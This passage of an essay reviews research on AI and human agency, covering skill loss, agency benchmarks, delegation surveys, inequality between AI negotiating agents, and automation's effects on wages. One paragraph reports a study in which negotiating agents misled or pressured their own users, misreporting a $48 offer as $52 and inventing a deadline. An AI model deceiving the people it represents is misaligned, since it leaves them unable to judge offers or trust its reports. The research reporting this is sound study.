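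Adaptive preferences can also pass the test. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the deep principles that guide a person across situations. A woman might accept mistreatment as part of marriage because of such a principle, and an assistant that argued with her might be imposing its own values. Sometimes her acceptance will depend on a false belief, such as that the law can't help her, and then the requirement of accurate beliefs applies. An assistant could correct the mistake and ask what she wants for her daughters without telling her what to value. If she still accepted her situation, she would count as empowered under the definition, but Nussbaum would disagree.

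### When losing a skill matters

Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower people. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, but relying on GPS hasn't made them less able to get where they want to go. They say the loss matters only when people need the skill to see the world accurately, make their own judgements, or act on their values.

Coding is a good test because people increasingly have to check code that AI has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two tasks and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the largest gap on debugging (finding and fixing errors). The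 AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, participants who handed the coding over completely did gain some speed.

These engineers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had, and they took the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they caught up later. But debugging, unlike navigating by the stars, is a skill people still need. Anthropic, which ran the study, points out that people will need such skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. A developer who can't debug may not notice when the AI is wrong, so this loss counts by Sharma and colleagues' own test.

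The design of an AI tool may affect how much people learn. In a study reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), people using a purpose-built learning tool learnt more than people using a plain AI assistant, by about half a standard deviation. The groups were small, the plausible effect ranged from 0.1 to 1 standard deviation, and the researchers measured only short-term learning. Outperforming a plain assistant also doesn't show that the tool is better than studying without AI, and Shen and Tamkin's participants did better without AI.

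Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied people who were already skilled before they used AI, 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal, because changes in the patients or the season might also explain the drop.

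A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
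|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the period with AI than before it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, so a small effect could have gone undetected. They also had about 17 more months of practice by then, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

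Both studies may be right. When Budzyń and colleagues tested the Polish doctors without AI, the doctors were still using it for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Doctors might search less actively while they are used to having help, which would be less worrying than forgetting how to search.

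Even a lasting loss could be worth accepting. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Suppose a hospital gained that much whenever the tool was working and lost the Polish 6 points whenever it wasn't. It would come out ahead if the tool was available for a share *p* of examinations such that

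*12.5p > 6(1 − p)*

which is true when *p* is above about 32%. The figures come from different countries and shouldn't guide a real hospital, especially as the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. But they show why the GPS argument depends on access. A patient cares whether somebody finds the growth, and it matters little to her whether the doctor or the software saw it first, as long as the software is there.

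Likewise, the tenant loses little by forgetting how to write a formal letter if she can always get help with one. But if she forgets how to read a lease, she can't tell whether her agent has read it properly, and she is stuck if the company withdraws the agent the week before she has to sign.

### Testing the assistants

Developers who try to build assistants that avoid these problems need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another AI model then marked the tested models' replies, starting each at ten points and deducting some for each fault. The table gives the average scores as percentages.

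| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24% | Four of the newest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, scored 62% to 81%; twelve older ones scored under 10% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's odd but harmless value | 42% | Meta's models averaged 56%, Anthropic's 25% |
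| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 40% | xAI's models did best, with 51% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% | Anthropic's averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26%, xAI's 18% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or financial adviser, for example | 33% | Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, Claude 4 models 12% to 24% |

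Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at respecting unusual values. In those tests, a user might care a great deal about palindromes, words that read the same backwards, and have to choose between a palindrome and more money. Models lost points for steering the user towards the money. xAI's models had nearly the opposite profile, and did worst on the two behaviours that most require resisting the user's requests. The fall in Claude's score for social boundaries suggests that newer models don't automatically support agency better. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

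Some of the tests measure less than their names suggest. In the learning test, the imaginary student asks for guidance without the answer, so a model that gives the answer has failed to follow instructions. Shen and Tamkin's finding raises the harder question of what an assistant should do for someone who just wants working code. In the decision test, by contrast, the user asks the model to decide, often because of stress, and the model loses points if it does. That penalty is sensible if the question is whether to quit a job, but it may leave an exhausted person no closer to a decision.

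People also disagree about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark some of the same replies and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Individuals' agreement with the average of the other people was only 0.32. The AI marker's agreement with the human average was 0.58, so it was closer to the typical view than most people were, but that average reflects only a weak consensus.

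More fundamentally, the benchmark has no real users. It can show that a model asks a question before answering, but not that anyone made a better decision as a result, or that the model keeps asking questions through a long conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the scores to rank models or as a training target. A model trained to raise its score might learn to ask a question before every answer, even when the user had already explained everything.

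### What people want to hand over

Designers could instead ask people which decisions they want to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area by how much of it they would want AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if AI could do the whole task.

Travel had the highest average, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, 1.51, and nearly a third of answers in that area were "none". Across all areas, people chose complete delegation 15% of the time and no delegation 16% of the time. Those who trusted the AI more wanted to delegate more. Those who worried that delegation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, but this worry made much less difference than trust. People therefore seem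 to share Acemoglu's concern about losing a sense of purpose but give it little weight.

Survey respondents were least willing to hand emotional support over to AI, but it was among the things Angela valued most. A respondent with a therapist and close friends can easily imagine grieving without AI, but Angela had fewer people to turn to. The respondents were also judging imaginary agents, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, so the results may not hold for people who rarely use it.

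Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of consequential decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to work autonomously but let them "approve and review major changes". The written answers support this conclusion less clearly than Wheeler and colleagues suggest. Nearly half of respondents asked for AI to carry out the task itself, and two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. Some may have thought oversight too obvious to mention, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

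People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, even after the researchers accounted for trust and expected savings. They may have learnt that it works, become less practised at doing the task themselves, or got used to not doing it. Wheeler and colleagues suggest following people over time, which would help distinguish these explanations if researchers also tested how well people could do the task without AI.

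## Do AI agents narrow or widen gaps between the people they represent?

Two tenants who use AI agents to negotiate identical leases may get different rents because one has a better model or gave her agent better instructions. A neighbour may have no agent at all. These gaps need separate remedies. Giving every tenant the same model, for instance, wouldn't help someone who can't explain what she wants. Sharp and colleagues described agentic inequality in terms of availability, quality and quantity, and said that the size of such gaps in practice was mostly unknown. Researchers have begun to measure them, mostly in experiments with small sums or imaginary goods.

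### Better and worse models

The closest thing to a real market so far is *Project Deal* (2026), which Anthropic ran for a week among its San Francisco staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

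The company ran four copies of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Nobody knew that the models differed. Because they were assigned at random, the results can't simply reflect better hagglers having better agents.

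People completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku, a weaker model, did. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the market that counted, the average person took part in about five deals, so having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them roughly $14 on prices alone.

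Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers paid them $18.63, but part of this gap may reflect differences in what the two groups bought. Comparing like with like gives a smaller difference of $2.45. Anthropic adds that even this may be too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling.

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they traded with colleagues they would see again. Strangers might bargain harder, and people who know less about AI might give worse instructions. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it charges more for Opus than for Haiku and benefits if customers think better models get better deals.

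Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who hadn't made the models they tested, reached a similar conclusion, however. *The Automated but Risky Game* simulated sales of real cars, homes and electronic devices. The buyer's agent had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles against each other. GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit for its sellers as GPT-3.5, an older model that closed plenty of deals but on thin margins. To test the effect of unequal agents, the researchers compared seven pairings of models on the 39 sales that all seven had completed. Weak seller agents facing strong buyer agents gave away substantially more than strong seller agents did.

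Some agents also made mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. Some buyers' agents went over their users' budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost.

### Who gains more from an upgrade

The landlord is the seller in a lease negotiation, so it matters whether a better model helps buyers and sellers equally. Liang and Xu (2026) tested this in simulated supply contract negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, and their results can be compared with those of the other two experiments. In the table, the buyer's share is the part of the total gains from a deal that goes to the buyer.

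| Experiment | Effect of a better model for the buyer | Effect of a better model for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Buyer pays $2.45 less | Seller gets $2.68 more |
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | Discount grows by at most 2.6 percentage points | Discount shrinks by up to 14.9 percentage points |
| Liang and Xu | Buyer's share rises from 35% to 38% | Buyer's share falls from about 52% to 38% |

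The 52% is an inference from a 17-point swing that Liang and Xu report when the stronger and weaker models switch sides. Their figures also suggest that upgrading both sides equally may favor the seller. The buyer got 41.9% of the gains when both sides used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 37.9% when both used the stronger GPT-5.2. The difference is small and comes from one company's models. If the same held for leases, a city that gave both landlords and tenants stronger agents would leave tenants with a slightly smaller share of the gains.

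The seller's advantage may depend on the setting. It was large in the two simulations and nearly absent in Anthropic's market, where the same people both bought and sold and could usually find another trading partner.

### When a stronger model is the worse choice

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many goods to order and what to pay, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was likely to be. More capable models were better at finding deals that benefited both sides. The best model from each company captured 98.9% of the possible gains on average, the middle ones 96.4% and the oldest 91%. The oldest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the best.

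The split of the gains between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company had made the model. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, evidently because Qwen sellers gave a lot away. Deals made by Qwen's best model captured nearly all the possible gains, but when it sold to the other companies' best models, it kept only 27% of them, while Google's best model kept 48%. A supplier who chose the Qwen model for its general ability would have kept a smaller share than with either of the other two.

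Liang and Xu don't establish why this happens. The companies use different training data and methods to shape how their models behave, and a model that has learnt to be accommodating may concede too readily when it bargains. Tests of general ability wouldn't reveal this, because a model can work out a good price without holding out for it. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one still did better for its buyer, so ability helps when other things are equal.

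These results lend some support to a guaranteed minimum, which Sharp and colleagues called universal basic agency. A middling model avoided nearly all the disastrous contracts, so people may not need the best agent to avoid the worst deals. But whoever chooses a public agent for tenants should test how much of the gain it wins for them when it negotiates against the agents landlords use.

### Losses that people do not notice

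A tenant whose cheap agent gets her a worse deal could switch agents if she knew. After Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus deals, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Without knowing this, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

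The participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas the tenant sees only the rent she was offered. If people can't spot a worse agent even when they can compare results, ordinary customers are unlikely to spot one.

But these results don't quite show that people didn't notice. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings may also measure something other than price. Someone glad to be rid of a broken bike can sincerely call $38 a fair price, especially if they had told the agent they would accept it. Both they and the buyer could rate the sale a 4, even though the seller got $27 less than in the other market.

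Asking the agent how the negotiation is going may not help either. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with and without a user, played by another AI model, who could talk to the agent during the bargaining. In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled or improperly pressured that user. In one case, it reported an offer of $52 when the offer was $48. In another, it said it would close the deal within two minutes unless the user objected, although the game had no time limit.

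Whether agents misreported offers had no measurable connection with how much their users earned. But users can't judge whether to accept an offer if their agent misreports it.

### Different users of the same model

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested whether negotiation results become more alike when everybody uses the same model. They had people write instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf, and compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's, and if anything more. We might have expected them to vary less, because a shy person and a confident one would send the same negotiator.

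To check whether luck in who faced whom explained some of that variation, the researchers matched each agent with different opponents. *Agentic Interactions* reports that results still varied with who had written the instructions. The writer's identity mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more. Marginal Revolution's blog post on the paper, *Agentic interactions* (2025), quotes the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what one really wants. People differed considerably in this ability, and their personal characteristics predicted their level of it.

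Delegating a negotiation to an AI agent may make the result depend less on how well people negotiate and more on how well they instruct the agent. A tenant who hates confrontation but writes clearly could do much better through an agent, while a neighbour who is persuasive in person might do worse. Whether this narrows the gap between rich and poor depends on who is good at instructing agents. If they are mostly educated people who already negotiate well, agents will add to their advantage.

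Project Deal seems to contradict this, because asking for a tough negotiator made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the advantage disappeared once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Anthropic assigned models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and aggressive sellers may differ from friendly ones in what they own and want. The estimated effect of tone is also imprecise. Anthropic's figures are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anywhere from about $3.30 less per item to about $4.50 more, so an aggressive tone could have saved buyers as much as the $2.45 that a better model did. Tone is also only one part of an instruction, and a good price limit or a clear account of what matters most could be worth more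 than telling the agent to be aggressive.

An agent's tone can affect the outcome when it is extreme enough. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports that in simulated sales between agents given different personalities, competitive sellers won 65% of their games at an average price of 56, while altruistic ones won 15% at an average of 44. In Project Deal, by contrast, an employee's instructions could be as mild as asking the agent to be nice because the buyers were coworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues' contest also suggests that instructions make a difference, since dominant agents took more of each deal and warm ones closed more deals.

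Users may have more influence through settings that they don't know about. Liang and Xu gave each agent a patience setting, which determined how much value a deal lost if it was delayed. At 0.9, a deal in the next round was worth 90% as much as the same deal now, and at 0.4, only 40%. These settings explained 90% of the variation in how agents divided the gains, partly because the researchers varied patience widely and told each agent the other's setting. But users can choose settings that don't match their circumstances. A tenant who has to move by Friday could have her agent bargain as though she had a month, if she knew that she could. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so most people would need advice.

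Giving an agent more information can also hurt the user. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulations, agents with bigger budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. This is partly because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, the result suggests that a well-off user could pay more by telling her agent how much she can spend.

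On preferences, however, agents generally need to know more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the agent's. Of the 45 possible pairs of books, the agent put 61%, or about 27, in the same order as the person, where guessing would get 22 or 23. That is respectable after five minutes, but it still leaves about 18 pairs in the wrong order. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their people, rather than because they traded badly. In the earlier experiment, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

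Anthropic then reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But the researchers supplied those instructions, so the reruns didn't measure how much people's own ability to explain themselves matters, as Imas and colleagues did.

### The value of having time to take part

People also differ in how much attention they can give an agent. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, users who stayed involved earned 13.7% more on average than users who only gave the agent a written description of what they wanted. Users who sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. Those who gave substantive replies at the start and then left the agent alone gained 7%.

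The benefit of user involvement came mainly at the other side's expense. When the parties were dividing $100, involvement raised the user's payout by about 26%. In three games about the price of a single item, it raised the payout by about 36% for an unspecified good, 12% for a bicycle and 1% for a used car. It made no significant difference in two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. Only one side had a user present, so the experiment can't show what would happen if both did, though they couldn't both come out ahead when dividing a fixed sum.

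A conversation at the start gave about half the benefit of full involvement. For the tenant who works nights, an agent that asked the right questions before it began would therefore reduce the disadvantage of being asleep while her landlord's managers followed the talks. A better model might reduce it further. Involvement raised payouts by 19% on average with Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model from Project Deal, but by only 1.7% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't statistically significant. If this pattern holds generally, people who can't afford the better model will have to make up for it by spending more time involved. The evidence for the pattern is weak, though, because it comes from only two models, both made by the same company.

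### People without an agent

Agents could help most those people who never negotiate now. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, gives comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease as examples of tasks that weren't worth the effort but could become worthwhile with agents. Someone who already haggles over her rent has less to gain, so agents might narrow the gap between her and people who don't.

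AI agents might also benefit people who don't use them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while a blue one might be worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another. If the first player gives the second a blue chip in exchange for a green one, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

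Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested a move that the player could accept or reject. A coach commented on the move the player had in mind. A delegate made the move itself. On each turn, players could also decide without the AI.

The adviser was the most popular option, preferred by 44% of players, compared with 19% for the delegate. But groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals were better for the group than people's own in all three games, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored them, while the delegate carried them out. Zhu, Thain and colleagues describe the gains for the individuals who delegated as only suggestive.

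This counts against Acemoglu's preference for advisers, at least where people want only to make money. But the researchers had assigned each chip a value, so the AI had exact information about what its user wanted. Claude had only a five-minute talk about books to work from, which didn't give it such exact information. When an agent misunderstands its user, the user's interference may prevent a mistake such as buying a second snowboard.

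The most hopeful result is that players acting without help gained 21.6% more when somebody else used the delegate, because the delegate made better offers to everyone. Agents therefore don't always profit at the expense of people without one. But these players had chosen not to use help that was available to everyone in their group, so they weren't excluded. The game also offered many trades that could benefit both sides. A tenant and a landlord's agent arguing over how to split £200 have much less room for mutual gain and more to dispute.

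In the study by Qian and colleagues, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains in one version of the game, and groups of AI agents achieved 62%. The AI agents made more generous offers than people did and accepted more of them. But people and AI agents never played each other, and the models dated from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether a person facing a current agent would benefit from that generosity. A company that trained its agent to hold out for better terms would remove it.

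Even an agent that helps poorer people most can widen the gap if fewer of them use it. Suppose better-off tenants now negotiate £200 a year off their rent, and poorer tenants £50. An agent would save a better-off user another £60 and a poorer user another £100, because poorer tenants hardly negotiate now.

| Who uses an agent | Better-off tenants' average saving | Poorer tenants' average saving | Gap |
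|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £200 | £50 | £150 |
| Everybody | £260 | £150 | £110 |
| 80% of better-off tenants and 30% of poorer ones | £248 | £80 | £168 |

The gap narrows only if

*aₚ × gₚ > aᵣ × gᵣ*

where *a* is the share of each group that uses an agent, *g* is the average gain to a user, and *p* and *r* stand for poorer and richer. With 80% of better-off tenants using agents, at least 48% of poorer tenants would have to use them just to keep the gap where it was. None of the experiments measured adoption by income.

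### Evidence from real markets

Companies already hold some of the records that could answer these questions. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, has one that bargains for individual sellers. Walmart could compare prices for suppliers of different sizes before and after it introduced the agents, to see whether small firms lost out. A marketplace could run a stronger test by offering its agent to a random half of sellers and recording how both halves and the buyers fared.

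A city's housing service could run a trial among tenants whose leases are about to end, randomly offering them no agent, a basic one or the best available. Half of those with an agent would also get ten minutes with an adviser who helps them explain what they want. Comparing the two agents would measure the gap between models, and comparing tenants with and without the adviser would show how much of the gap between users better instructions could close. Comparing everyone offered an agent, including those who never switched theirs on, with everyone who wasn't would show the effect of the offer in practice.

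The researchers would have to record each tenant's income and what she wanted before the talks began, since a lower rent may be a poor result for someone who cared about a longer lease. A landlord who concedes £40 a month to tenants with agents might recover it from those without, so the trial should offer agents to most tenants in some buildings and few in others, and track the rents of those who got no offer. It should also last long enough for landlords to improve their own agents, since the first year's savings might then disappear. Agents would have narrowed the gap if poorer tenants' results ended up closer to everyone else's, even after counting tenants who didn't use them.

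A consumer regulator could copy the design of Project Deal to find losses that people don't notice and so can't report in surveys. It could send several agents to the same sellers with identical instructions and publish the price each one paid. A tenant on a free plan would then have some idea whether a paid plan would save her more than it cost.

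## When does automation strengthen workers, and which workers?

The tenant's wages partly determine whether she can afford to refuse a bad lease, and AI may change her wages more than her rent. Suppose she answers calls at night for an insurance company. The company could use AI to answer the easy calls, to suggest what she should say, to decide which nights she works, or to do the whole job. People call all of these automation, but they would have very different effects on her pay and her power over her work.

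### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often start from the task model, which Acemoglu developed with Pascual Restrepo. It divides production into tasks and assigns each one to workers or machines. When machines take over a task, workers receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, which is called the displacement effect. If the machines also do the task more cheaply, output grows, and so does the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. New tasks that people do better than machines can restore some of the share that workers lost.

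Total pay is output multiplied by labour's share of it. If *Y* and *s* are output and labour's share before automation, and *Y′* and *s′* are the same things afterwards, total pay rises only if

*Y′/Y > s/s′*

Suppose an economy produces £100 billion and 60% goes to workers. If automation cuts their share to 50%, output has to grow by 20% to keep total pay at £60 billion. If output grows by only 5%, total pay falls to £52.5 billion, but new tasks that restored workers' share to 60% would raise it to £63 billion. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they displace workers without raising productivity much, as a phone menu might if it replaced a receptionist and frustrated callers.

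The model explains why automation can help or hurt workers as a group, but it is less useful for understanding how a particular worker fares when she asks for a raise.

### Being hard to replace

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, took up that problem in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people become substitutes for them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and leaves them dependent on whoever controls the machines. Machines that complement people leave them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. (He thought workers' political power was at stake too.)

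A simple bargaining model, which is not Brynjolfsson's, shows how this could work. Suppose the tenant could earn £90 a night elsewhere, and she and the company split evenly whatever they gain by working together instead of parting. Her pay is then

*b + ½(v − b − f)*

where *v* is what a night of her work earns the company, *b* is the £90 she could get elsewhere, and *f* is what the company would make without her.

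| Technology | What her work earns the company | What it would make without her | Her pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £200 | £0 | £145 |
| Software that could do her job badly | £200 | £80 | £105 |
| An assistant that only experienced staff can use well | £260 | £0 | £175 |
| An assistant that makes any newcomer nearly as good as she is | £260 | £140 | £105 |

In the second row, she loses £40 a night even if the company never switches the software on. In the fourth row, the assistant makes her more productive, but she still earns less than she did without it. The assistant helps whoever holds the job, but it also makes her easy to replace. So we can't tell whether a tool strengthens workers just by checking that someone still uses it. A union would help, since the company could replace her with a newcomer but probably couldn't find 300 newcomers in one night.

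### Which tasks the machine takes

Two jobs that lose similar tasks to machines may fare differently, although the task model predicts that they will fare similarly. Autor and Thompson (2025) show this in *Expertise* with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took over | Less expert work, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert work, such as computing prices |
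| What remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Typical hourly pay, 1980 and 2018, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 (up 39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (down 13%) |
| Jobs, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (down 32%) | 538,000 to 1.48 million (up 175%) |

Their explanation assumes that a worker can do any task up to her own level of expertise but none above it, and that she must be able to do every task in her job that hasn't been automated. When a machine takes over the easy tasks, the job becomes more demanding, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more. When it takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls.

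Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how far its description used rare words that belong to one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. When occupations lost their less expert tasks, wages generally rose and employment fell. The reverse happened when they lost their expert tasks. Separately from expertise, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks.

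The insurance company could use AI to make the tenant's job more skilled or less skilled. If AI resets the passwords and she handles the disputed claims, the company will want fewer but more skilled people, and she will do well if she is one of them. But almost anyone could do her job if AI works out the disputed claims and she only reads the answers aloud in a kind voice.

It isn't clear which group of clerks automation strengthened. Multiplying the number of jobs by hourly pay gives a rough measure of each group's total earnings. Between 1980 and 2018, that total fell about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. Average hourly pay in 2018 also leaves out accounting clerks who left because they couldn't do the harder work. Nearly a million more people found work as inventory clerks, though some of that growth presumably came from online shopping. Autor and Thompson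 acknowledge that accounting clerks' jobs may have declined because companies needed only so much bookkeeping, not because too few people qualified. Their account also assumes that people must still do the tasks machines leave, which would offer little reassurance if AI could do nearly all of a job's tasks.

### Who gains from an assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) compared 5,172 customer-support workers with and without an AI assistant, which their company introduced in stages. The assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with access solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

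The assistant seems to have spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) takes the result as a sign that AI can flatten the early learning curve. That is good for a newcomer, but for someone with ten years' experience it looks more like the case in the fourth row of the bargaining table, because the company has copied what made her valuable. The study's main result is about productivity, so it doesn't settle how the workers and the company would divide the gain in the long run.

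An AI assistant can also help stronger performers and hurt weaker ones. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference on average. But owners who had been doing well did 15% to 20% better with it, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been struggling did 8% to 10% worse.

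The two studies probably found different results because they looked at different kinds of work. Customers keep asking support staff the same questions, and the company has a record of good answers. A shopkeeper has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits her shop, and the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. If so, the ability to judge advice is a conversion factor in Sen's sense, and the least successful owners had less of it. Both tools left decisions with people, as Acemoglu recommends, but in Kenya this did not protect the people who most needed help.

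### Young people and exposed jobs

Studies of workers who use AI assistants don't include people who never get hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for them in records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could affect.

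The study found no widespread loss of jobs. But after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three, a relative decline of about 19% for the exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. People who aren't hired have no employer to bargain with and no colleagues to strike with. They may also be worse off later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice, and people who never get a first job can't gain that practical knowledge.

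They also compared occupations by how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the tasks in them. Where people mostly had Claude do the tasks, young workers' employment declined. Where people used it to help them do the tasks, employment was flat or rising, with the clearest gains among workers over 40. This is what we would expect from the Turing Trap. Base pay has hardly diverged, though, so the wage changes that Autor and Thompson found over four decades have not appeared yet.

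None of this establishes that AI caused the gap, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say themselves. They measured whether AI could affect a job, not whether the employer had bought any, and several other things happened at about the same time:

- The most exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 percentage points and then fell by about 30. About 13 points of the fall only undid the boom, which leaves 17 to explain.
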